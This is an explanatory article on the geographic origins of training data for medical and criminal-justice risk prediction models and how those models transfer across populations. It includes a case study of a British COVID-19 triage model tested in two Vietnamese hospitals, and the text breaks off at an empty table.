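# Where the training data of medical and criminal-justice AI come from, and how well the models transfer to other countries

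## How prediction models are built, tested and moved

A prediction model uses recorded facts about a person to estimate how likely that person is to have a disease, develop one or commit another offence. Doctors use such models to decide whom to test, treat or admit. In criminal justice, they are called risk assessment tools, and their scores inform decisions on sentencing, treatment and release. *The key role of base rates* (Weber, Schnyder and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of these tools worldwide at more than 400. Researchers have built most models in both fields using data from people in high-income countries. A hospital or court elsewhere that wants a model therefore often starts with one from abroad and has to find out whether it works there.

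### From records to a risk score

Developers build a prediction model using data on a training population, a group of people whose outcomes are already known. These might be 10,000 patients with chest pain, with records of their ages, blood pressures, test results and whether they were having a heart attack. The most common simple method, logistic regression, multiplies each predictor, such as age or blood pressure, by a weight and adds the results to a fixed number, the intercept, which sets the baseline risk. The formula is ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, where p is the predicted probability, a is the intercept, the x's are the predictors and the b's are their weights. A computer searches for the intercept and weights that best fit the known outcomes.

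A neural network may have millions of weights where a regression has a dozen, and it can work directly on an X-ray. But both are fitted on the same principle. In both cases the weights describe the training population, and the fitting doesn't guarantee that they describe anyone else. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study by Davis and colleagues that compared several kinds of model. They used 2003 admissions to US Veterans Affairs hospitals to build models of kidney injury in hospital patients, with methods including logistic regression, random forests (which combine many decision trees) and neural networks. They then ran the models on patients admitted up to 2012. Over those years the share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and the predictions of all the models drifted away from the actual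 rates.

### Measuring how well a model works

Researchers most often report the AUC, or area under the curve (some papers call it the AUROC, c-statistic or c-index). The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen person who had the outcome a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It depends only on how the model ranks people.

To act on a score, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the model flags a person as high-risk. Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom it does not flag. A doctor or judge knows whether a person was flagged, but not the outcome, and wants to know what the flag means for that person. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, and the negative predictive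 value is the share of unflagged people who do not.

Predictive values depend heavily on the base rate, the share of the population that has the outcome. Suppose a test has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and a clinic uses it on 1,000 patients, half of whom have the disease. It flags 400 of the 500 sick patients and, wrongly, 100 of the 500 healthy ones, so 80% of the flags are right. Now take the same test to a place where 5% have the disease. It flags 40 of the 50 sick patients and 190 of the 950 healthy ones. Only 40 flags in 230 are right, about 17%, although sensitivity and specificity have not moved. For a base rate b, the general formula is:

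positive predictive value = (sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

Forensic researchers know this problem well. Weber's Swiss-based team pooled validation studies of four widely used risk assessment tools to get a single sensitivity and specificity for each tool. They then applied the formula using the lowest and highest current reoffending rates they could find.

| Tool and outcome | Sensitivity | Specificity | Lowest base rate → positive predictive value | Highest base rate → positive predictive value |
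|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of Service Inventory-Revised (any offence) | 64% | 57% | 27%, Austria → 35.5% | 53%, Netherlands → 62.6% |
| Static-99R (sexual offences) | 46% | 86% | 2%, Germany → 6.4% | 13%, Australia → 33.4% |
| Ontario Domestic Assault Risk Assessment (partner violence) | 82% | 61% | 13%, Germany → 23.6% | 46%, Australia → 63.8% |
| Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (violent offences) | 62% | 70% | 13%, Austria → 23.4% | 21%, Germany → 35.2% |

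On these figures, about one in four people with a high score on the partner violence tool get a new police record in Germany, compared with nearly two in three in Australia. That comparison is fairly sound, since both base rates cover whole cohorts over one year. The comparison for sexual offences is much weaker, because the German rate comes from a national cohort over three years and the Australian rate from high-risk offenders with mental disorders over five. The calculation also holds sensitivity and specificity fixed across countries, although the underlying studies used different thresholds and up to half of them had a higher risk of bias. The arithmetic is still valid despite these limits, and it shows that low scores are fairly reliable when reoffending is rare. At the lowest base rates, 81% to 99% of the people rated low-risk did not reoffend. Weber and colleagues conclude that courts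 should read these tools mainly as percentile ranks (where a person stands among other offenders) and treat the printed reoffending rates with caution. That is safer, but a percentile rank doesn't give a judge the probability of reoffending that the tool seemed to offer.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. Of 100 people with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 should have the outcome. Suppose that everyone in the target population, the people on whom a hospital means to use the model, has three times the odds of the outcome that the model assumes. Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence, so a predicted 10% is 1 to 9. Tripling that gives 3 to 9, or 25%. Similarly, a predicted 2% should be about 6%, and a predicted 50% should be 75%. The predicted risks are too low, but the ranking of patients is unchanged. The AUC is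 also unchanged if people with the outcome have the same spread of scores as before, and people without it do too. Otherwise it can shift slightly. A doctor who treats patients with a predicted risk of 20% or more would leave untreated everyone with a predicted risk between about 8% and 20%, even though their actual risk is above 20%.

Errors of this size occur in practice. Van Calster and colleagues report that EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, gave patients in Great Britain and Ireland an average risk of 7.6% at the end of a study that ran from 2001 to 2011, when the actual death rate was 2.8%. Its AUC did not systematically decline over the decade. A good AUC from abroad is therefore weak evidence that a model's predicted percentages are accurate. It is often the only evidence available, because researchers report calibration less often than ranking, according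 to *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024).

Developers usually begin with internal validation, which tests a model on people from the same source as the training population and detects weights that fit chance patterns in the records. External validation tests the finished model on people from another place or time, but a single test shows only how the model performs in that place and time. Researchers tested one model of COVID-19 deaths in hospital on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries and found a pooled AUC of 0.77. Van Calster and colleagues report that, in a new group, the AUC should be expected to fall between 0.63 and 0.87, and the number of deaths between 0.23 and 1.89 times the number predicted.

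### What can differ in a new place

Five things can differ between the training and target populations, and several can differ at once: the base rate, the case mix, how people measure or record the predictors, the strength of the link between a predictor and the outcome, and the definition of the outcome.

Case mix is the make-up of a population by age, severity, competing diagnoses and other traits. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) shows that a change in case mix affects a model differently from a change in the base rate. If only the base rate changes, and sick and healthy people each look as they did before, the AUC stays the same but calibration fails. If only the patients' traits change, and a given set of traits still carries the same risk, a well-calibrated model stays calibrated but its AUC changes. The AUC usually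 falls where patients are more alike, because the model has less to tell them apart by. One study of 104 cardiovascular models found a median AUC of 0.76 in the original data and 0.64 in new patients, and about a third of that drop came from the new patients being more alike. In practice, a move to a new population rarely changes only one of these things, and van Amsterdam's check on published validations had no figures on calibration.

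The way data are measured and recorded can cause errors that nobody notices where the model was built. Van Calster and colleagues describe a neural network that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were alike in age, sex, weight, pain, recent falls, the scanner used and the priority of the order, the AUC fell to 0.52, close to guessing. The model had apparently relied in part on how the hospital handled its patients, which another hospital may do differently. Similarly, research studies of prostate cancer ask every man about his family history, while an ordinary clinic may note only the striking cases, so a recorded family history indicates a higher risk in the clinic's files than in the study's.

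The link between a predictor and an outcome can also differ between populations. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) cites two dementia models built on data from younger people. Body weight and cholesterol are related to dementia differently at different ages, and in an older group the models underestimated low risks and overestimated high ones, even after researchers had corrected the baseline risk.

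The outcome being predicted, "reoffending", may mean a new arrest, a new conviction or a return to prison, and countries differ on whether they count fines, traffic offences and misdemeanours, according to *A Systematic Review of Criminal Recidivism Rates Worldwide*. Yukhnenko, Farouki and Fazel (2023), in *Criminal recidivism rates globally*, found two-year reconviction rates of 18% to 55% among released prisoners and warned that direct comparisons can mislead. Different counting rules may explain some of the apparent differences in base rates.

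### Ways of updating a model

A hospital or court that finds a model wanting can do several things short of starting again. In rough order of how much local data they need, they are:

1. Set a new threshold. The model stays as it is and only the line for flagging people moves. In the example of the tripled odds, the doctor would treat from a predicted 8% instead of 20%. The percentages remain wrong.
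2. Set a new baseline risk, by re-estimating the intercept. This is one number, and it would fully repair the tripled odds.
3. Rescale the scores, by also multiplying all the weights by one common factor. This helps when predictions are too extreme or not extreme enough.
4. Re-estimate the predictors, giving some or all of them new weights. This becomes necessary when the links between predictors and outcome differ.
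5. Fine-tune the model: start from its existing weights and train it further on local records. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Data Gaps in Healthcare*, found researchers doing this with regressions as well as neural networks, mostly between developed regions.
6. Rebuild the model from local records alone.

Recalibration means correcting the baseline risk, with or without rescaling. Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022), in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, reviewed 70 guidance papers and found broad agreement that recalibration is often enough when the model still ranks people well, and that re-estimating more weights takes more data. They found no such guidance for deep neural networks. A common rule of thumb is that even checking a model takes at least 100 people with the outcome and 100 without.

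*Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (Ma, Jia and Zhang, 2026) compared ways of updating a score built on a 2015 survey of US school students. In four later surveys, the score's AUC held at 0.85 to 0.86, but it overestimated the average risk in three. With 250 new records, which typically included only 19 to 27 suicide attempts, re-estimating every weight cut the AUC by about 0.04. Correcting only the baseline risk did better in all 50 repetitions for every survey. With 2,000 records, this correction brought the score close to the observed rates in at least 92% of repetitions. The study tested the score across years, not countries, so its results don't show how to update a model for a hospital abroad, where the weights themselves may be wrong.

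Recalibration can also introduce errors, so Swaminathan and colleagues want researchers to find out first why a model's percentages are off. For example, a hospital might recalibrate another hospital's model of cancer recurrence because its own pathologists grade tumours differently. If it then adopts the other hospital's grading, the recalibrated model will give wrong percentages, although the original would have been right.

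## Which countries the data come from

How often a hospital or court has to rely on a model from abroad depends on where researchers have had the data to build one. Nobody keeps a register of all prediction models, so the available counts come from surveys of published papers, in which reviewers note the country of each dataset. These surveys miss models that companies and ministries never wrote up. Some surveys count the populations on which researchers built models, while others count the populations on which they tested or used finished ones.

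Most surveys group countries by the World Bank's income classes (low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high). The bank assigns the classes by gross national income per person and updates them every July. According to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026), 11% of economies are now low-income, down from 30% in 1987. Six countries moved up a class in July 2026, none into the high-income group. One was Viet Nam, which moved from lower-middle to upper-middle, so older studies of Vietnamese hospitals list the country in a lower class than its current one.

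### Models of violence and reoffending

The most recent count in criminal justice covers only machine-learning models that predict violent behaviour. For *Machine learning for violence prediction*, Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2025) searched nine databases and Google Scholar up to September 2025 and found 38 studies with 40 models and 2,362,029 people. They describe the populations as mostly from high- or middle-income countries, with high-income countries dominant by number of participants.

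The supplementary table gives a country for every study. Of the 40 models, 19 come from the United States and 17 from other high-income countries: three from Canada, two each from the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Australia, and one each from Portugal, Spain, Switzerland, Austria, Sweden, Finland, South Korea and Taiwan. Four come from middle-income countries (Brazil, China, Colombia and Bangladesh), and none come from a low-income country.

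Even those four models add less evidence than they seem to. The Brazilian model predicts violent crime in general, the Colombian one violent behaviour, the Chinese one violence by hospital patients and the Bangladeshi one violence between partners. All 15 models that the table lists under reoffending come from high-income countries. The Brazilian, Chinese and Colombian models also have AUCs of 0.96 to 0.99, three of the four highest in the review, whereas the AUCs of the reoffending models range from 0.68 to 0.85. The three high AUCs are more likely to come from a flaw in the data or the analysis than from exceptionally good models, because violence is hard to predict and nobody had tested these models on outside data.

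Of the 38 studies of violence models that Kozhevnikova and colleagues reviewed, only three included external validation. All three are American, and the AUC fell by 0.04 to 0.16 in each. The review therefore contains no test of a violence model in a country poorer than the one where it was developed. The reviewers rated 31 of the studies at high risk of bias and recommended none of the models for use.

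Their search covered neural networks, random forests and similar methods whose workings are hard to inspect. It left out the simpler scored instruments that courts commonly use, and models of reoffending in general. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reviews validation studies of 11 of those instruments, so its count shows where researchers have tested the tools, not where the tools were built. It includes 36 studies of 597,665 people in seven countries, all high-income. Nineteen studies are from the United States, five each from Canada and Australia, three from Austria, two from the United Kingdom, and one each from Germany and Singapore.

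In the 16 studies that had more than 500 participants and did not involve the tools' developers, AUCs ranged from 0.57, not much better than guessing, to 0.75. Only two of the 36 studies reported calibration, both for Static-99, a tool for sexual offences. In one, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. The review includes no tests from middle-income countries, and hardly any evidence from anywhere that the predicted percentages are right.

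The third survey covers forensic patients, people whom courts or prisons have sent to secure psychiatric hospitals. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, searched four databases up to November 2022, without language limits, for studies of how well tools predict offending after discharge. They found 50 publications covering 36 tools and 10,460 people. The studies came from Austria, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States is a minor source in this survey, with two publications compared with eleven from the Netherlands. The leading country varies with the kind of tool, but all 12 countries are high-income.

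Most prisoners are in low- and middle-income countries. *Mental illness and HIV amongst female inmates in Durban, South Africa* puts the share at 70%, and *Predicting Violent Reoffending in Individuals Released From Prison in a Lower-Middle-Income Country* puts it at more than two thirds. Worldwide, 11.7 million people are in prison on any given day, according to *Global Prison Trends 2026*, by Penal Reform International and the Thailand Institute of Justice. Based on the country figures in *World Prison Population List* (Fair and Walmsley, 2024), the United States holds about 16% of the prisoners who could be counted, and China, Brazil and India together hold about 28%. The United States supplied almost half of the violence models, while the other three countries together supplied two, neither of them from India.

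The number of prisoners is only a rough measure of need, since many poorer countries don't use risk assessment tools. But it shows how many people would face such a tool for the first time if those countries adopted one.

### Medical models

The best-known country shares for medical AI come from *Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities* (Celi, Cellini and colleagues, 2022). The team searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, for AI papers from 2019, and trained a language model to pick out the original clinical studies in English. The model selected 7,314. The country shares rest only on two random samples of 300 papers each, which the team checked by hand. They could identify the country of the data in 505 papers, of which 206 (40.8%) used American data and 69 (13.7%) used Chinese data.

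The estimate from 505 papers is less exact than its decimal places suggest. Celi and colleagues pooled two samples that they judged comparable, but the American share was 48.8% in one and 32.7% in the other. Two random samples of this size from the same list would differ by that much less than once in a thousand draws, so either the sampling or the labelling must have varied. A safer estimate is that the United States supplied about a third to a half of the datasets in English-language papers that year.

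Middle-income countries other than China account for 27 of the 505 papers. Five of these used data from India, which has about 1.4 billion people, and two used data from Africa, one from Zambia and one from South Africa. The only low-income country listed is North Korea, with four papers, all in one sample. "North Korea" is probably a mistake for South Korea.

These figures are now seven years old. In a newer survey, *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, Chen, Li and Lin (2026) looked at models that regulators had approved or hospitals were using. They started with 296,499 papers published between 1998 and January 2024 and narrowed them down to 510 studies of such models, first with language models trained for the task and then by hand. They dropped 339 of these because the papers gave too little information about the patients or the results, which left 171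 studies of 209,772 patients. The survey shows where the patients in these evaluations were, which may differ from where the training data came from.

In the 164 studies with patients from a single country, 62.2% of the patient groups came from high-income countries, 32.9% from upper-middle-income countries, 4.9% from lower-middle-income countries and none from low-income countries. The high-income and upper-middle-income shares add up to the 95.1% that Chen and colleagues report. China supplied the most groups (47), ahead of the United States (31), the United Kingdom (11) and South Korea (10).

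The table sets the five surveys side by side, with countries in their present income classes.

| What the reviewers counted | Total | United States | Other high-income | China | Other middle-income | Low-income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning models of violence | 40 | 19 | 17 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Validation studies of sentencing tools | 36 | 19 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Studies of tools for forensic patients | 50 | 2 | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
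| Clinical AI papers from 2019 | 505 | 206 | 199 | 69 | 27 | 4 (probably an error) |
| Patient groups in studies of deployed medical models | 164 | 31 | 71 | 47 | 15 | 0 |

Almost all criminal-justice data come from high-income countries. Medical data come from high-income countries and China, with very little from anywhere else. In the survey of deployed models, China supplied 47 of the 54 patient groups from upper-middle-income countries. All other middle-income countries together supplied 15 of the survey's 164 groups, or 9%. If China's income per person rose past the World Bank's high-income threshold, the high-income share of the same groups would rise from 62% to 91%.

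A large share of data from middle-income countries therefore gives a hospital in Bolivia or Ghana little assurance that a model will work for its patients. Chen and colleagues note that the Chinese and American patients came mostly from affluent regions or cities, so the Chinese data don't represent all of China either.

The data are also concentrated within the United States. Stanford HAI's *The Geographic Bias in Medical AI Tools* (2020) describes a review by Stanford researchers Amit Kaushal, Russ Altman and Curt Langlotz of five years of papers on deep-learning models for diagnosis. Among the American studies whose patients they could locate, 71% used data from California, Massachusetts or New York, and about 60% used data from those three states alone. Thirty-four states contributed no patients. "American data" in the surveys above therefore often means data from a few large teaching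 hospitals on the coasts. The researchers did not test whether the models worked worse in the missing states, so the result is a reason to check for harm but not evidence of it.

*Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal and Perinatal Mortality Prevention* (Gutiérrez Jiménez and Márquez Díaz, 2026) reviewed 46 studies from 2018 to 2024 on predicting deaths around birth and related outcomes such as premature birth. Europe produced 39.1% of the studies and North America 30.4%, but more than 80% of newborn deaths occur in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. The reviewers did not search PubMed directly and may have missed some clinical papers, but a few more would hardly close so large a gap. *Artificial intelligence based predictive models for early sepsis detection* (González Garcés, Valencia García and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies from intensive care units on sepsis, a life-threatening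 reaction to infection. These studies came mainly from high- and upper-middle-income settings, above all China and the United States.

### Why so few data come from poorer countries

The most basic obstacle is that many hospitals have no digital records to train models on. Nievelstein, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in children's radiology in *Current challenges for global equity related to the implementation of artificial intelligence*. In some low-income settings, X-ray machines still produce film, the electricity supply is unreliable and the internet connection is too slow to send large images. Many facilities have neither electronic patient records nor a digital archive for scans. About 90% of the world's children and adolescents live in low- and middle-income countries, but a 2021 review cited in the paper found that those countries accounted for 3% of machine-learning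 studies in child health, while high-income countries accounted for 82%. The paper is a position statement by specialists, not a systematic survey.

Even where records exist, they may have too many gaps to use easily. Gutiérrez Jiménez and Márquez Díaz found that birth registers and administrative health records, the most common sources in their review, were often missing 15–30% of their values or more. Laboratory results and measurements taken during labour were frequently absent altogether. Researchers can estimate missing values statistically, but they cannot recover a predictor that was never recorded.

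Reoffending models also need linked registers. To learn who reoffends, researchers must follow people for years after release and match each prison record to later police or court records, which requires a reliable way to identify the same person in both systems. Even rich countries do this unevenly. Fazel and colleagues point out that most American studies could search only one state's databases, so a person who moved away and was arrested in another state was counted as not having reoffended. Countries with good national registers end up supplying tools to others. For example, researchers took a tool built on Swedish records to the Netherlands, Tajikistan and England.

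Many countries lack even an overall reoffending rate. Yukhnenko and colleagues found reoffending statistics for only 10 of the 50 countries with the largest prison populations. Without that rate, researchers cannot build a new model for a country or make the simplest correction to an existing one, which is to adjust its baseline risk to the share of people there who reoffend.

Money affects both the development and the validation of these models. Nievelstein and colleagues mention limited research funding and, for children's imaging in general, a small market that gives companies little reason to invest. In criminal justice, according to Fazel and colleagues, government agencies pay for most validation studies and often commission the tool's own developers to do them. A country that has not bought a tool has no such agency to pay for a study and no developer commissioned to do one.

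Consent and data-protection rules restrict what researchers can collect and share. Children cannot legally consent to the use of their scans, and a parent's consent may not cover uses of the data decades later. In many low- and middle-income countries, the law is unclear on whether health data may be stored on remote servers or sent abroad, which alone can hold up a project. Some reluctance to share is well founded. Nievelstein and colleagues warn that companies could use images from poorer countries to build expensive products that mainly benefit richer ones, so the extra data from looser rules would not necessarily improve care for the people who supplied them.

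Researchers also tend to use whatever data they can get, so they draw more on places that have already published some. Celi and colleagues found that 24.0% of authors were at Chinese institutions and 18.4% at American ones, yet American datasets outnumbered Chinese ones three to one. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the first two are based on authors and the third on papers, but the most likely explanation is that many researchers outside the United States were building models on American patients' data. Public collections of American data make this easy, and such collections are scarce elsewhere. Celi and colleagues cite a finding that 172 countries, with about 3.5 billion people, had no public collection of eye images. Projects to build datasets in such countries have begun, but they barely appear in the surveys yet.

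### Accuracy at home and elsewhere

An uneven supply of data would matter less if models worked equally well everywhere. Chen and colleagues tested whether they do by comparing the deployed models with clinicians who had judged the same cases. They measured accuracy, the share of judgements that were correct. The P value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference, and researchers usually call a gap significant when its P value is below 0.05.

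| Patients | AI models | Clinicians | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 81.7% | 77.8% | below 0.001 |
| In the country or city where the model was developed | 82.9% | 77.3% | below 0.001 |
| In another country or city | 74.1% | 76.3% | 0.45 |
| In high- and upper-middle-income countries | 81.6% | 77.5% | below 0.001 |
| In lower-middle-income countries | 76.7% | 82.2% | 0.48 |

In the places their training data came from, the models beat the clinicians by 5.6 percentage points. Elsewhere they were 2.2 points behind, but the difference was not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues call this a "performance parity paradox", meaning that the models lose their lead in new places and in underrepresented groups but perform about as well as clinicians. They argue that a model as good as a competent clinician is still worth having where specialists are scarce.

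The argument is reasonable, but the figures do not establish its premise. In richer countries the models were 4.1 points more accurate than the clinicians, a highly significant difference. In lower-middle-income countries they were 5.5 points less accurate, but this larger difference was not statistically significant, largely because only eight of the patient groups came from those countries. The results there are compatible with equal performance, but also with models that are clearly worse than the local doctors.

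Chen and colleagues also worry that clinicians in poorly equipped hospitals may set a low standard for a model to match. But in their data, clinicians in lower-middle-income countries scored higher than those in richer countries. With eight groups at most, this difference shouldn't be given much weight either.

"Elsewhere" is also a broad category. It includes models that moved between cities in the same country as well as those that crossed a border, so the 74.1% does not specifically measure transfer from a rich country to a poor one. The results at home and elsewhere also come from different studies, with different models, diseases and patients, so the drop from 82.9% to 74.1% is not a measured decline in any one model. The models used elsewhere may have had harder tasks, but clinicians did almost as well on those cases as on the home ones (76.3% against 77.3%), which counts against that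 explanation. Accuracy also depends on the base rate. If 95% of patients are healthy, a model that calls everyone healthy is 95% accurate but misses every patient who is ill.

Finally, the search covered more than two decades, ending in January 2024. Most of the models were specialised systems that read scans, tissue samples or similar test results, so the survey is of little help in judging the general-purpose language models that clinics have since begun to try. It gives good evidence that the older, specialised systems outperformed clinicians where the models were developed, but no evidence that they did so elsewhere. To measure how much accuracy a model loses when it is used in a new place, researchers have to test the same model in both places.

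## A British COVID-19 triage model in two Vietnamese hospitals

Yang, Dung and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, tested a model that researchers in Oxford had built to recognise COVID-19 in patients arriving at hospital. They ran it in four English hospital groups and in two infectious-disease hospitals in Vietnam, which was then a lower-middle-income country. The model ranked English patients fairly well but Vietnamese patients hardly better than chance. Training on a few hundred local records recovered part of the loss. The Vietnamese patients differed from the English ones in so many ways besides their country's income that the study cannot attribute the poorer performance to moving a rich country's model to a poorer one.

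### The model and its record in England

In 2020, hospitals could wait up to three days for the result of a PCR test, the laboratory test for COVID-19, and had to choose a ward for each new patient in the meantime. Soltan, Kouchaki and colleagues built a model to help with that choice (*Rapid triage for COVID-19 using routine clinical data for patients attending hospital*, 2020). It used vital signs, such as heart rate and temperature, and routine blood tests, which are usually ready within an hour of arrival. Its main use was to rule out COVID-19, so that patients without it could go straight to a COVID-free ward.

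The version used in Vietnam was trained on emergency patients from Oxford. The cases were 701 patients who tested positive in the first wave, up to June 2020. The controls came from 114,957 hospital visits before December 2019. These patients could not have had the virus, whereas patients who tested negative in 2020 might have, because PCR tests miss some infections. The researchers matched each case with 20 controls of similar age, so about 5% of the patients in the training data had COVID-19.

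Soltan, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world evaluation of rapid and laboratory-free COVID-19 triage for emergency care*, tested the approach on 72,223 patients in Oxford, Birmingham, Bedfordshire and Portsmouth, of whom 4,600 had COVID-19. The AUC of their main model was 0.86 to 0.88 at the three outside hospital groups and in Oxford. The patients without COVID-19 had come to hospital during the pandemic and tested negative, so the result did not depend on comparing people from different years. The team also ran a faster version in an Oxford emergency department, where it gave a result a median of 45 minutes after arrival, compared with more than seven and a half hours for PCR. Doctors there, who did not see the model's results, sent 53 patients to the area for suspected cases who later tested negative. The model had cleared 31 of them. Only ten patients in that trial had COVID-19,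 too few to give a good estimate of how many cases the model would miss.

Models also transferred well between English hospitals. Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, trained neural networks at each of the four hospital groups and tested them at the others. The unchanged models had average AUCs of 0.86 to 0.92. Sensitivity was less consistent, averaging 67% in Portsmouth and 71% in Birmingham against a target of 85%. Because the models still ranked patients well, the simplest fix, choosing a new threshold on local data, was enough to raise these figures to 79% and 88%.

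### Predictors missing from the Vietnamese register

The Vietnamese data came from the Critical Care Asia Registry, a database that hospitals use to monitor and improve intensive care. It held 14 of the 25 predictors in the full UK set: five vital signs and nine blood values. The missing predictors included C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, and the counts of each type of white blood cell. Soltan and colleagues had found that C-reactive protein and the counts of two of these cell types, eosinophils and basophils, had the greatest effect on the original Oxford model's predictions.

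Yang and colleagues therefore retrained the model on the Oxford records, using only the 14 shared predictors. They tried logistic regression, XGBoost (a method that combines many decision trees) and a small neural network. In the English hospitals the AUC was now 0.76 to 0.82, compared with 0.86 to 0.89 in earlier studies of the same patients. The AUC had thus fallen before the model was tested outside England. A hospital that compares a model's published AUC with its own result could easily attribute a drop to differences in its patients when the cause is predictors missing from its database.

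The white-cell counts probably account for most of this loss. The fast version tested in England used only vital signs and a full blood count, which includes the white-cell counts but not C-reactive protein, and its AUC was still 0.84 to 0.85.

At least one of the two Vietnamese hospitals could supply the white cell counts. *Mitigating machine learning bias between high income and low–middle income countries* (Yang, Clifton and colleagues, 2024) trained models jointly on UK and Vietnamese records, and used counts of all five types of white cell from the Ho Chi Minh City hospital for the same number of patients (1,820). C-reactive protein is not a routine admission test there, so those results really are missing. But linking the register to the hospital's other records might have supplied the white cell counts and recovered much of the lost accuracy without any new modelling.

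Other hospitals may have no such records to link. Li and colleagues cite an Asian resuscitation research network in which several key variables are more often available from Japan and South Korea than from Thailand, Malaysia or Turkey.

### Results in Ho Chi Minh City and Hanoi

The neural network did best of the three methods in Vietnam. Its AUC was 0.577 (95% confidence interval 0.551 to 0.604) at the Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.515 (0.491 to 0.541) at the National Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Hanoi. The Hanoi interval includes 0.5, the AUC of random guessing, so that result is compatible with guessing.

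The researchers had set the threshold in Oxford to give a sensitivity of about 85%. Sensitivity in Vietnam was close to that, at 90.8% in Ho Chi Minh City and 83.1% in Hanoi, but specificity was only 13.9% and 15.9%. The model flagged most patients whether or not they had COVID-19. In Ho Chi Minh City it flagged 91 of every 100 patients with the disease and 86 of every 100 without it. In Hanoi it flagged patients without the disease slightly more often than patients with it (84 versus 83 of every 100).

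The model is meant to rule out COVID-19, so its accuracy matters most for the patients it clears. The disease was present in 74.7% of the patients in Ho Chi Minh City and 65.4% of those in Hanoi. With so many patients infected, only about a third of those the model cleared at either hospital were free of the disease, compared with more than 94% in the English hospitals. In Hanoi, staff could have done about as well by picking patients at random, since 35% of all patients there did not have COVID-19.

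A new threshold could not have fixed this. Changing the threshold reduces missed cases only by adding false alarms, or the reverse, and when a model ranks patients almost at random, no threshold gives a good balance between the two.

The team also tried to fill in the 11 missing predictors. For each Vietnamese patient, they found the UK patients who were most similar on the 14 shared predictors, blended those patients' values for the rest, and ran the full UK model on the completed records. The AUC rose to 0.590 in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.522 in Hanoi, though the Hanoi gain was well within what chance could produce. Sensitivity fell to 66% at both hospitals, while specificity rose to 47% and 35%. The small benefit is unsurprising, because an eosinophil count estimated this way adds no new measurement of the patient and relies on blood values being related to one another in Vietnam as they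 are in England.

### Fine-tuning compared with local training

Yang and colleagues next tried to improve performance by using Vietnamese records, either to fine-tune the UK neural network or to train a new one from scratch. They took the earliest 40% of each hospital's patients and used half for training (about 360 in Ho Chi Minh City and 320 in Hanoi) and half for choosing a threshold. They then tested each model on the same hospital's later patients and on the other hospital's patients.

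The table gives the AUCs with the 14 shared predictors, and the 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Tested in Ho Chi Minh City | Tested in Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| UK model, unchanged | 0.577 (0.551–0.604) | 0.515 (0.491–0.541) |
| UK model, fine-tuned in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.707 (0.654–0.756) | 0.653 (0.627–0.677) |
| UK model, fine-tuned in Hanoi | 0.656 (0.599–0.712) | 0.650 (0.623–0.675) |
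| New model, trained only in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.664 (0.613–0.716) | 0.639 (0.615–0.663) |
| New model, trained only in Hanoi | 0.608 (0.585–0.634) | 0.662 (0.604–0.717) |

Every model whose training included Vietnamese records did better than the unchanged UK model, even when those records came from the other Vietnamese city. This part of the result is reliable. Records from a few hundred local patients were more useful for training than the whole Oxford dataset.

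It is much less certain that the UK model adds anything to the data from those local patients, though there is good reason to expect it to. A neural network trained from scratch starts with random weights, and with only 360 patients from which to learn how 14 measurements combine, it can easily fit chance patterns. A network that starts from the UK weights already has combinations that were useful in a far larger set of patients, so training on the local records only has to adjust them. Some of these combinations may carry over even when the final score does not. The adjustments have to be small, because large ones can overwrite what the network learned from the UK data, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

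In Ho Chi Minh City the fine-tuned model scored higher than the locally trained one, 0.707 to 0.664. Their intervals overlap heavily, but both models were tested on the same patients, so a direct comparison is fairer, and it gave a P value of 0.01. In Hanoi the locally trained model scored 0.662 and the one fine-tuned there 0.650, a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.458). The best fine-tuned result in Hanoi, 0.653, came from the model fine-tuned in Ho Chi Minh City and was still below the local model's score.

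The intervals also leave out some of the uncertainty, because the researchers computed them by resampling only the test patients. They don't reflect how much the AUC would change with a different 360 training patients, which could be a good deal with so few. The local models may also have been a weak comparison, because they were all neural networks, which tend to need more data than simpler methods. In the joint-training study, XGBoost reached an AUC of 0.836 at the Ho Chi Minh City hospital, while the standard neural network reached only 0.723. A fairer test of borrowing a model would compare the fine-tuned network with the best simple model that a hospital could build alone.

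None of the repaired models was good enough for triage. The fine-tuned ones had a specificity of 33% to 42%, so they would still have flagged 58 to 67 of every 100 patients without COVID-19. Also filling in the missing predictors raised the best AUC to 0.727, but the gains from that step could again have been due to chance.

### Country or type of hospital

The English and Vietnamese tests differed in much more than the country.

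| | Oxford training data | English tests | Vietnamese tests |
|---|---|---|---|
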